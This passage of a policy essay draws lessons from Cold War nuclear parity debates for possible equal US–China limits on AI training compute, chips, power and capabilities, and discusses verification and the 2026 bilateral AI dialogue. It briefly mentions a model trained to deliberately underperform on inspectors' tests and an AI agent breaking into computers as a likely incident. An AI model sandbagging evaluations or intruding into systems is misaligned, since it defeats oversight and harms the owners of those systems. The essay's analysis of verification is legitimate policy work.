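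One respondent agreed that neither country could win a nuclear war, but thought the Soviets wrongly believed they could. He concluded that the United States should buy weapons that made it appear to believe it too. Kull asked how he knew the Soviets weren't doing the same. He laughed and said he didn't, and that if they were, both sides were wasting money.

Kull's interviews are strong evidence that some officials supported matching forces without believing in their military value. They do not show how common this was in Washington, because he selected people with a particular outlook. He was also convinced from the start that their views were unrealistic, and his questions may have led some of them to concede more than they otherwise would have. The reviewer, a veteran of the American nuclear debate, shared his conviction.

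Kull's respondents offered no persuasive evidence that matching particular Soviet weapons would make a real difference in a war. Their claims about foreign opinion were also mostly assumptions, so foreigners' own views have to be studied separately.

### How others reacted

Soviet leaders did respond to American nuclear weapons. In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that Soviet leaders in the late Cold War did not feel safely protected by their ability to retaliate, because they worried that American technology might let the United States destroy too much of the Soviet force in a first strike. "MAD" stands for mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side can escape retaliation. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* cites their study as one of several that found that states constantly try to cancel out a rival's nuclear advantage.

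This evidence suggests that retaliation was less certain, and the balance more important, than Jervis's argument requires. It gives less support to people who worried about appearances, because the Soviets were reacting to accurate missiles and to threats against their submarines and command systems, all of which could affect a war. They would have had reason to fear these even if a treaty had given the United States the lower total.

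As the Soviet Union was collapsing, the contractor BDM interviewed former senior Soviet defence officials for a study it prepared for the Pentagon in 1995. According to the History News Network, a general recalled an exercise in which Brezhnev learned that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industry. Asked to push a button, Brezhnev trembled and wanted his defence minister to confirm that it was only an exercise. His reaction suggests that he did not expect to gain much from a lead in launchers, though one general's memory cannot show how he would have bargained in a crisis.

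The evidence gives little support to the fear that allies would move toward Moscow. In October 1960, newspapers published leaked polls by the United States Information Agency, the government's overseas publicity service. In Britain and France, more people thought the Soviet Union was ahead militarily than thought the United States was. The United States was in fact far ahead in nuclear weapons, and both countries stayed close to Washington. But the polls measured only public opinion, and the British and French governments had better information.

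The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, knew the real figures. In a London lecture in October 1977, he said that SALT had neutralised the strategic forces of the two superpowers, which made Soviet advantages within Europe more important. His concern helped lead to NATO's 1979 decision to deploy the missiles that the INF Treaty later eliminated. As Nitze predicted, an ally had reacted strongly to the nuclear balance, but it reacted to parity and asked for more protection. China, too, moved closer to the United States in the years when the Soviet arsenal was growing fastest.

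American warnings caused some of the anxiety abroad. Kull found that people who wanted new weapons regularly proclaimed a dangerous imbalance to get money for them, and European leaders then worried that they would look weak if nobody corrected it. In the early 1980s, the supposed danger to American silos was called the "window of vulnerability". The Scowcroft Commission said that the silos' weakness was much less serious when one considered submarines and bombers too, but it also called a one-sided Soviet ability to destroy hardened targets "extremely unstable". The New York Review of Books therefore overstates the case when it argues that the window closed because the commission said there was no such window. Still, the reassurance owed a good deal to official words, because the 50 MX missiles that the United States later put into old silos did not make the silos any safer.

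The remaining audience is a country's own public, which concerned Kissinger most in 1974. Researchers have since run survey experiments, which give people different versions of the same story to isolate the effect of the detail that changed. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim described trade policies to Americans and varied which country gained and which lost. People who saw the two countries as competitors sometimes preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner over one that helped both. In *A Preference for War* (2016), Matthew Gottfried and Robert Trager used a hypothetical international dispute and found that approval of a settlement depended on how fair the division seemed and how the foreign leader had spoken.

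These experiments support Kissinger's political advice. A president who signs an agreement that gives his country the smaller share probably starts at a disadvantage, especially when the other country is a rival. But the experiments dealt with trade and hypothetical disputes rather than missile limits, and participants heard only one short account. The experiments can't show who would have won a real debate in which Ford told voters about MIRVs, as he was confident of doing, and Jackson told them about launchers.

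### Whether crises turned out differently

The nuclear balance might not have changed what any country got, even if leaders thought about it and other governments noticed it. Political scientists have looked for an effect in the outcomes of crises. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig accepts Jervis's view of a crisis as a contest in taking risks, but argues that the country with the larger arsenal will accept a greater risk of nuclear war because it expects to suffer less in one.

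The idea can be put into a simple calculation. Suppose a country values the thing in dispute at V, would lose C in a nuclear war, and will get what it wants if it stands firm and war does not follow. With a probability of war p, it does better by standing firm than by giving up as long as:

p < V / (V + C)

If V is 1 and C is 100, the country will tolerate a risk of about 0.99 per cent. If the country had a superior force that could destroy enough enemy weapons to halve C, it would tolerate 1.96 per cent, and its opponent should back down first.

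The same calculation shows why the argument carries little weight in a dispute over ceilings. If damage rose in proportion to the number of launchers on the other side, then with 2,400 Soviet launchers against 2,200 American ones, the Soviet Union's losses would be about 92 for every 100 the United States suffered, and it would tolerate a risk of 1.08 per cent instead of 0.99. Even this small difference is exaggerated because, as McNamara's figures showed, damage rises more slowly than the size of the force. The gap in forces was far larger in October 1962, when the United States had about 17 times as many deliverable weapons as the Soviet Union.

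A country that destroys enemy missiles before launch may save some of its own people. Kroenig can therefore praise the ability to destroy weapons and measure the result in deaths without contradicting himself, although Preble and Ruiz (2026) accuse him of contradiction in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*. Their stronger objection is that leaders in actual crises did not think they could keep the damage to a tolerable level.

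Kroenig tested his theory on 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises. He found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win, even after he allowed for conventional strength and how states get into crises. A later version of the analysis, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, says superior states were more than ten times as likely to achieve their basic goals.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann replied that the pairings came from only 20 crises. According to the database that Kroenig used, the superior side won ten of these, which Sechser and Fuhrmann compared to a coin flip. But this comparison is unfair to him, because most of the other ten had no winner:

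| Outcome of the 20 crises, as Sechser and Fuhrmann list them | Number |
|---|---|
| The side with more nuclear weapons won | 10 |
| The side with fewer won | 2 |
| Neither side won | 8 |

The list names both the United States and the Soviet Union as winners of the 1956 Suez crisis, so the weaker side shares in a third victory. The superior side still did much better than its opponents, but its superiority may not be the reason. That side was usually the United States, which also had the world's strongest navy and economy.

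The result also depends on judgements about who won and who was superior. The database counts the Cuban missile crisis as an American victory, although Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The list has the Soviet Union as the superior side in the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan, which makes sense if one counts every kind of nuclear weapon, but the United States had nearly twice as many strategic warheads. The analyst has to make the same choice of measure that divided the SALT negotiators.

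Some cases on the list fit Nitze's fears badly. He thought the United States had clear superiority from 1961 to 1963, yet the Soviet Union is listed as winning the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961. Of the five superpower crises after 1972, when the Soviet Union had more delivery vehicles, the United States won one (over the Middle East war), the Soviet Union won two (Angola and Afghanistan), and neither won the other two. Congress cut off money for the American-backed side in Angola, and Afghanistan was on the Soviet border, so launcher totals are not needed to explain either outcome.

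In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another, such as giving up territory. They report that nuclear states were no more successful than others. Threats by nuclear states worked about 20 per cent of the time, compared with more than 30 per cent for other states. They reason that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing land that a country wants to keep, and that a nuclear attack over anything less than survival would bring an enormous backlash.

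These percentages rest on few cases. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of their later book, counts ten successful threats by nuclear states. At a success rate of 20 per cent, that implies about 50 threats, so the rate would have been 30 per cent if five of the failed threats had succeeded. The book also compares nuclear states whose opponents had no nuclear weapons with states that had none themselves, and Preble and Ruiz give success rates of 16 and 33 per cent respectively.

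In an online exchange, Kroenig (2013) called the new dataset fundamentally flawed. In some of its results, states with weaker conventional forces made more successful threats, which he thought absurd. A reader suggested that this might be because weak states make threats only when they expect to win. Kroenig answered that Sechser and Fuhrmann's own tests ruled this out.

*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026) argues that this kind of selection misleads both camps. When states can foresee a crisis and avoid it, the crises that still occur are between states fairly evenly matched in strength and commitment, so nobody can predict the winner beforehand. It is therefore hard to draw a firm conclusion from a list of crises. A larger arsenal might have kept weaker opponents from starting some disputes, and those successes would not appear in the data.

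Other researchers have tried to identify when the nuclear balance matters. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that crises work in different ways, which would explain why some studies find no effect and others a large one. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that nuclear superiority helps mainly when a state is weak in conventional forces, far ahead in nuclear weapons, and trying to resist a demand. Such a state threatens to escalate as a last resort. None of this supports the view that having 2,200 launchers instead of 2,000 would let a country make demands.

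Negotiators care most about whether an agreement lasts. In *Bargaining over Weapons* (2014), Cecilia Albin and Daniel Druckman found that fair treatment during arms control talks went together with more effective agreements. In earlier work on 16 agreements to end civil wars, they found that terms based on equality went together with a more durable peace. But governments that already get on well may find it easier to treat each other fairly and to keep their promises. Equality in a civil war settlement can also mean equal rights or treatment, which is much broader than equal numbers of weapons.

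The evidence from SALT is mixed. The unequal Interim Agreement took effect and in practice outlasted its five-year term, while SALT II, which set equal ceilings, never entered into force. But senators had accepted the unequal agreement partly because it was temporary.

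## What an equal limit on AI could count

When Jackson demanded equal numbers in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union were already counting launchers. The United States and China have no agreed unit for AI. They could limit the computing used to train each model, the number of AI chips each country has, the electricity its data centres use, or how well its models do on tests. The choice matters because the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, while its best models are only some months ahead of China's.

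Developers train a model by having specialised chips adjust billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until it does its tasks well. Training compute is the number of calculations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Running the finished model for users is called inference and uses the same kinds of chips. Since a model is a file, its owners can run as many copies at once as they have chips for. Analysts compare stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip that can do about 10^15 operations a second.

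### A ceiling on each training run

Two draft treaties would limit training compute, both with a main ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for every country. The earlier one, in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would ban countries from developing, possessing or using any AI system trained with more than that. Developers of systems trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. Governments would report their own large concentrations of hardware and negotiate later over an agency to check the reports.

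*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a much more detailed draft. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people at every mental task until researchers know how to control it.

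| Limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues | Rule for every country |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 FLOP | No training of new models |
| More than 10^23 FLOP | No further training of models that existed before the agreement |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Training only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Chips only in declared and monitored facilities |

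The chip rule supports the limits on training. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a hidden cluster of the largest permitted size would therefore find it hard to break the main ban, unless they could link it to many others.

This draft also makes the two leading countries equal in authority. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. Inspectors from either country could prevent a monitored training run from starting, wherever it was. Other countries would have the same numerical limits but not these powers, unless they joined the council.

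The proposed ceiling would require developers in both countries to change what they do. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train its R1 model, and that OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than the ceiling allows. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under the limit.

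That is true of new models, but the lead in existing ones would take longer to disappear. Under the 2025 draft, people could keep using models trained before the agreement. American companies have the strongest of these and mostly keep the weights to themselves, while Chinese developers often publish theirs, so Americans can use them too. An equal ceiling on new training would stop China from matching the older American models in the same way the Americans built them. Miotti avoided this problem by proposing to ban the use of models over the limit as well, but anyone who had already downloaded one could keep a secret copy.

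A ceiling on each training run also leaves out the number of models a country trains, the number of copies it runs, and the quality of its data and methods. A developer can use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, to gain some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without repeating it.

The definition of a FLOP also needs care. The 2023 draft defines it as a 32-bit operation, which might not cover the shorter formats developers now use for much of their training. The 2025 draft counts operations in any format. At Vladivostok, one missing word decided whether cruise missiles counted, and a similar detail could decide what a treaty on training compute covers.

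### Checking a training run

Satellite images, which could be used to count missile silos, don't show what a chip is calculating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors first locate the chips, then exclude sites too small for a large training run and check what the remaining sites are doing. Each data centre would keep a record of its computations, and inspectors could rerun some of them in a facility both countries trusted. They could then calculate whether the records left enough chip time unaccounted for to allow a secret training run.

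With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the records would have to be extremely accurate. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed would need about 700,000 hours to do that many operations. A country with a million such chips has nearly 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, so a cheat would need to hide only about one chip-hour in 12,500. A higher ceiling would be easier to check from the records, since a violation would use a larger share of the country's computing.

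Another method is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising, and give the example of groups of 128 chips, with connections fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the groups to train a model together. But 128 H100s on their own could reach 10^24 FLOP in under eight months, so a ceiling at that level would need smaller groups or an additional check. A secure processor beside each chip could record what the chip does, and they think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Most of the other technical methods need years of research. Until such methods are ready, inspectors would need far more access to data centres, where companies keep their most valuable secrets.

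### A ceiling on chips

If each country could have only a certain amount of computing power, the treaty would limit how many copies of a model it could run as well as how large a model it could train. The United States would have to do nearly all the cutting. Estimates of its lead depend on what one counts:

| Share of AI computing power | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| By where chips sold since 2022 ended up (October 2026) | 72% | about 10% |
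| By owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five largest companies only) | just over 5% |
| In a dataset of AI supercomputers (April 2025) | about 75% | 15% |

The newest figures, by location, come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. They show the United States ahead by about seven to one. The figures by owner, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), suggest a lead of at least 13 to one. The third row, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), shows five to one, but it is older and covers only large systems.

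The ownership figures leave out chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power in China, but the true number could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million. With a range that wide, the two governments might not agree on China's starting figure. NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent years trying to agree on starting figures for troops.

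Negotiators would also have to decide whose allowance should cover chips that a Chinese company rents in another country. Epoch AI notes that smuggling estimates don't include these chips. The United States has recently tightened its rules on such rentals in Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If a treaty counted chips by location, China could rent more abroad without using its own allowance. If it counted them by owner, the rented chips would use up the allowance of the American or Asian company that owned them. The dispute over American aircraft in Europe was similar, because the aircraft belonged to one country and were based in another.

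An equal ceiling above China's present level would give China the right to build up, but it might be unable to do so. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. In 1973, the American right to more launchers was theoretical because Congress might not pay for them, but China could have the money and still be unable to buy or make the chips.

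Two equal stocks might also differ in usefulness. An H100-equivalent measures calculating speed, and Epoch AI warns that the conversion works better for training than for other uses, where memory can matter more. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A country could therefore get much more work from its chips without exceeding a ceiling in H100-equivalents, just as both superpowers stayed within launcher limits while putting more warheads on the same launchers.

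To check the numbers, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and leave cameras to make sure nobody moved them. They could also locate chips by timing their replies to signals from servers around the world, because a quick reply means the chip is nearby. However, anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the reply. Inspectors would also need to track new chips from the factories and find those already sold, since a hidden stock would still be useful even if every new chip were tracked.

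### A ceiling on electricity

Data centres use a lot of power and need large cooling systems, which satellites can see. A limit in gigawatts would therefore be easier to check from a distance than a limit on chips. But power is a poor measure of computing, because the same amount of computing can need very different amounts of power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, or roughly 0.7 kilowatts each.

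These rough figures, which may not cover exactly the same equipment, suggest that China would get about a third as much computing from a given amount of power with Huawei's chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data to put China's share of the world's AI computing at about 11 per cent when measured in gigawatts, twice its share when measured by calculating speed. A power limit would therefore make China look closer to equality than it was.

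Under a common electricity limit near China's level, the United States would have to shut down data centres, though a smaller proportion than under a limit in H100-equivalents. Both countries could then increase their computing power within the limit by installing more efficient chips. A power meter also doesn't show whether a building is training a model, answering users or doing ordinary computing. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell these activities apart by power use if a government were trying to disguise them. Measuring electricity would be more useful for catching false reports about chips than for setting a treaty's limit.

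### A ceiling on what models can do

A treaty could instead forbid either country from building a model that scores above a certain level on agreed tests of skills such as finding weaknesses in computer systems. This comes closest to limiting the danger itself, and Scher and colleagues would prefer it in principle. They chose to limit training compute because nobody can confidently predict, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. Developers could test the model repeatedly during training and stop at the limit, but its abilities might jump past the limit between tests.

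American developers would reach such a ceiling first. Since 2023 they have made every model at the top of Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If the two countries agreed on a ceiling at today's American level and China kept progressing at the same pace, Chinese developers would reach it within about seven months, and neither country would have to give up any chips.

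Recent estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI mostly fall between three and nine months. On cyber tasks, the British government's AI Security Institute put China's best open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) four to seven months behind. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. It may be growing again. In November, Tom's Hardware reported that it could reach nine months, partly because Chinese companies were finding it harder to rent chips and American companies were making their models harder to distill.

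Test scores give a much less consistent picture. Stanford University's AI Index said the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent. But Tom's Hardware reports that the best public American model scored 65 points on an index from the company Artificial Analysis and the best Chinese one 47, or 28 per cent fewer. Artificial Analysis had just changed its tests, and Chinese models did worse on some of the new ones. Each government would have good reason to argue over which tests a treaty used.

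A country could also cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses, or by training a model to deliberately do badly on tests. Secure areas on chips could let inspectors run tests without seeing the model's weights, and could help them confirm that they were testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would be secure enough against a determined government. They also think researchers don't yet know how to test for many of the properties that matter. Two countries with equally capable models would still be very unequal if one could run seven times as many copies.

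### A leader with eight times the chips

Suppose the leading country has 8 million H100-equivalents and the follower has 1 million. Each uses a tenth of its chips for its largest training run, which lasts 100 days at 40 per cent of top speed. The follower can then put about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP into one model and the leader about 2.7 × 10^27. Equal limits on training, equal limits on chips and a freeze would affect the two countries very differently:

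| Rule | Leader | Follower | What stays unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10^24 FLOP | Largest run 2,700 times smaller; keeps all its chips | Largest run 340 times smaller; keeps all its chips | 8 to 1 in chips |
| No more than 1 million H100-equivalents each | Gives up 7 million | Gives up none | Methods, existing models and quality of chips |
| Freeze at current levels | Keeps 8 million but adds none | Keeps 1 million but adds none | 8 to 1 in chips and in largest possible run |

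The ceiling on training runs equalizes the size of the countries' new models, but the leader can train more of them. With a tenth of its chips, the follower could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, or some 1,250 runs a year. With the same share, the leader could do about 10,000 and keep the best result. The 2025 draft would prevent most of these runs by requiring inspectors' approval. The leader would still have eight times as many chips for running its models, so it could serve many more people and businesses.

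The level of the limit determines which country it restrains. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would require the leader to cut its largest run by nearly two-thirds, while the follower could triple its own. A limit of 10^28 FLOP would require no change from either. Only a limit below the follower's present level would require both to cut.

An equal limit of 500,000 H100-equivalents would require the leader to give up 7.5 million and the follower 500,000. A limit of 4 million would halve the leader's stock and let the follower quadruple its own if it could get the chips. The follower gains most from this rule, and the leader would have to switch off equipment that businesses use every day.

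A freeze is the simplest limit to begin because neither country has to remove anything. But it would write the follower's inferiority into the treaty, as a freeze in 1962 would have done with the Soviet Union's. The leader would also give up more planned growth. If both stocks would otherwise have grown to 2.6 times their size in a year, the leader would give up nearly 13 million H100-equivalents and the follower 1.6 million.

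The date of a freeze would matter more than it did in 1972, because the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. A country that expected a freeze could rush to install chips before it took effect, and negotiators would have to decide whether to count chips already on order. They would also have to freeze computing power instead of the number of chips, or each country could replace old chips with faster ones.

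### How better methods loosen a fixed ceiling

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If the ceiling is C and methods improve by a factor of g a year, then after t years a run at the ceiling does the work that would have needed this much at the start:

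C × g^t

If the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP and the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year, then after one year a country could stay within the limit and train a model that would originally have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP. After two years, that figure would be 9 × 10^24, more than twice what DeepSeek used for R1. After four years, it would be 81 times the ceiling.

To hold models at the same level of ability, the countries would have to lower the ceiling at the same rate. The ceiling would be about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years and reach 10^22 after a little more than four. By then, anyone with 16 unmonitored H100s could train in a week or two a model that had once needed the full 10^24 FLOP, so the limit on chip clusters would have to fall too, and eventually inspectors would have to worry about ordinary computers.

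The threefold figure is uncertain. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models released up to 2023. They estimated that the computing needed for the same performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. That range implies a gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, or about 3 to 28 times over two years. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, brought a 7.2-fold gain by itself, nearly two years' worth at the average rate. The study also predates "reasoning" models, which improve their answers by doing more computing when they are used. A limit on training does not count that computing.

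A treaty could slow these gains, since developers often need large experiments to find better methods. The 2025 draft goes further and bans research into more capable general AI, on the grounds that a limit on training would fail without such a ban. Checking what researchers are thinking about is much harder than counting chips, though the draft suggests interviews and protection for whistleblowers. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

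The gains need not be the same in both countries. If the leader's methods improved threefold a year and the follower's twofold, then after two years a run at the ceiling would be worth nine times as much as at the start for the leader and four times as much for the follower. The follower could also improve faster, since a country short of chips has more reason to use them efficiently.

Both drafts provide for lowering the ceiling. Miotti proposes a conference in Geneva at least once a year. In the later draft, the head of the technical body could lower the ceiling immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. A country benefiting from better methods could therefore end the reduction by refusing to agree. It would be safer to write a yearly reduction into the treaty and require both countries to agree before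 stopping it.

### How far chips resemble launchers

AI chips are reasonable to count for some of the same reasons as launchers. They are physical objects, developers need thousands of them for the largest models, and only a few companies can make the best ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares the problems of checking large-scale AI training with those of checking nuclear treaties. It found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, but weaker systems did have them, especially when inspectors concentrated on declared sites. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite such weaker inspections.

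Baker thinks AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if engineers first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's secrets. He also suggests starting with a limited system and expanding it, as the superpowers did when they accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before longer-range ones. His case is strongest while training needs thousands of specialised chips, and weakens as better methods reduce that number.

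A country could also scrap a missile without affecting its economy, but companies use AI chips for ordinary business. Most of the chips belong to a few private companies, which would have to bear the cost of a cut. AI models are also easier to copy than missiles. A stolen or published model works as well as the original, so a country could obey every limit on training and still acquire a stronger model from abroad.

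The uncounted improvements are also faster in AI than they were in the Cold War. The Soviet Union took more than a decade after 1972 to quadruple its strategic warheads. If what AI developers get from a fixed amount of training compute triples each year, it would quadruple in about 15 months.

The biggest difference may be that AI has no estimate comparable to McNamara's damage figures, which gave Fulbright grounds for dismissing a gap of several hundred launchers. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP as a cautious limit because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. Nobody knows how large a gap in computing power the weaker country could safely ignore, either.

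## Whether Washington and Beijing could accept equal AI limits

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly proposed a ceiling on training compute or AI chips. But American and Chinese officials have started to meet about AI, and each government has said what it wants from the other. An equal compute cap would require far more of them than anything they have agreed to so far.

### The dialogue that began in September 2026

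The two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, and then let the talks lapse. The talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the discussion, the Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

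Xi Jinping visited Washington at the end of that month. He and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the Trump administration's name for AI, and said the two sides would meet by November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses the term "AI" and says the next round will be in November.

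InfoCom, a Greek technology site, pointed out that the White House did not say when the incident channel would open, which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident had to be before one government told the other.

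The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement in September 1971, when they promised to warn each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons. The duty was the same for both, and neither had to give up a weapon to accept it. They signed their first limits on missiles eight months later, but they had begun negotiating those limits nearly two years before the 1971 agreement, and Washington and Beijing have not begun negotiating limits on AI.

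On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release and how it keeps human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

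The new understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and they still have to decide what counts as a major military action, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

It is unclear whether the officials held another round of their dialogue in November. UDN gave the 27th as the confirmed date. Three days before that, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still treated the meeting as upcoming in a commentary for Caixin, a Chinese business publication. News coverage in the following week does not seem to mention a meeting. UDN also wrote that the two sides had promised a round by the end of the year, so a delay would not necessarily mean that the talks had failed.

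### What each government wants

The stated aim of the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, was global technological dominance. That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

American officials spoke similarly in late 2026, even while describing agreements with China. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying of the AI race, "We must stay ahead." He argued that American laboratories at the frontier were the best defence against Chinese models, which he blamed for cyberattacks. He said human control of military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

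Trump's position has been less clear. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. Afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. These remarks are consistent if Trump will accept rules that leave the companies free to grow. Testing models before release would probably meet that condition, but a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on training would not, because developers already use more than that.

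China's government speaks more favourably of international rules. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned against letting a few countries and companies keep AI to themselves. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman was asked that September whether the dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI worldwide. He said the United Nations should remain the main channel, and that relations with the United States should rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

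Chinese officials use the same words against American export controls. In November the United States tightened its rules on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad. On 1 December China's commerce ministry said that Washington was trying to suppress Chinese AI and was interfering in China's normal cooperation with other countries, according to UDN. Three days later the foreign ministry warned of a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that all countries had a right to use technology for peaceful purposes, the Egyptian site El Balad reported.

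Chinese officials have so far asked for equal access to AI technology rather than equal limits on it. An American offer of equal limits that left the export controls in place would not meet that request.

### The case for equal limits

An equal cap would be easy to explain in either capital. An American president could tell Congress that China had gained no right the United States lacked, which was all Jackson had asked of a treaty in his amendment. China's leaders could tell their public that the United States had accepted China as an equal in the most important new technology. American export controls, by contrast, treat China as a country to be held back. The research on status gives some reason to think a government would value being accepted as an equal.

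Bessent and He have already used this kind of formula in trade, where the two governments plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. China sells much more to the United States than it buys, so the same sum covers a larger share of American exports than of Chinese ones. Because the sums are equal, neither government has had to tell its public that it accepted a smaller one.

Equal limits would also spare the negotiators an argument about how much a lead in chips should count against a lead in models, or against China's strength in electricity supply and manufacturing. The factors Muskie listed in 1972 had no agreed weights, and nobody has proposed any for AI. Other countries could join under the same limits without each negotiating its own.

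It is harder to say whether the public would insist on equality. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) cites polls from 2023 and 2025 as signs of public support for limiting AI development in the United States and Britain, but notes that data from most countries is sparse. General support for limits does not show whether the same people would accept limits that bound their own country more tightly than its rival.

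To test how China's obligations affect American support for a cap, a survey would have to describe the same cap to different groups and vary only those obligations. There seems to be no good evidence of this kind. In the trade experiments described earlier, some Americans preferred a policy that hurt the other country to one that helped both, which suggests that a cap binding only the United States would lose support. The experiments don't show how people would react to a cap that applied to both countries but set back the United States more.

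### The case against

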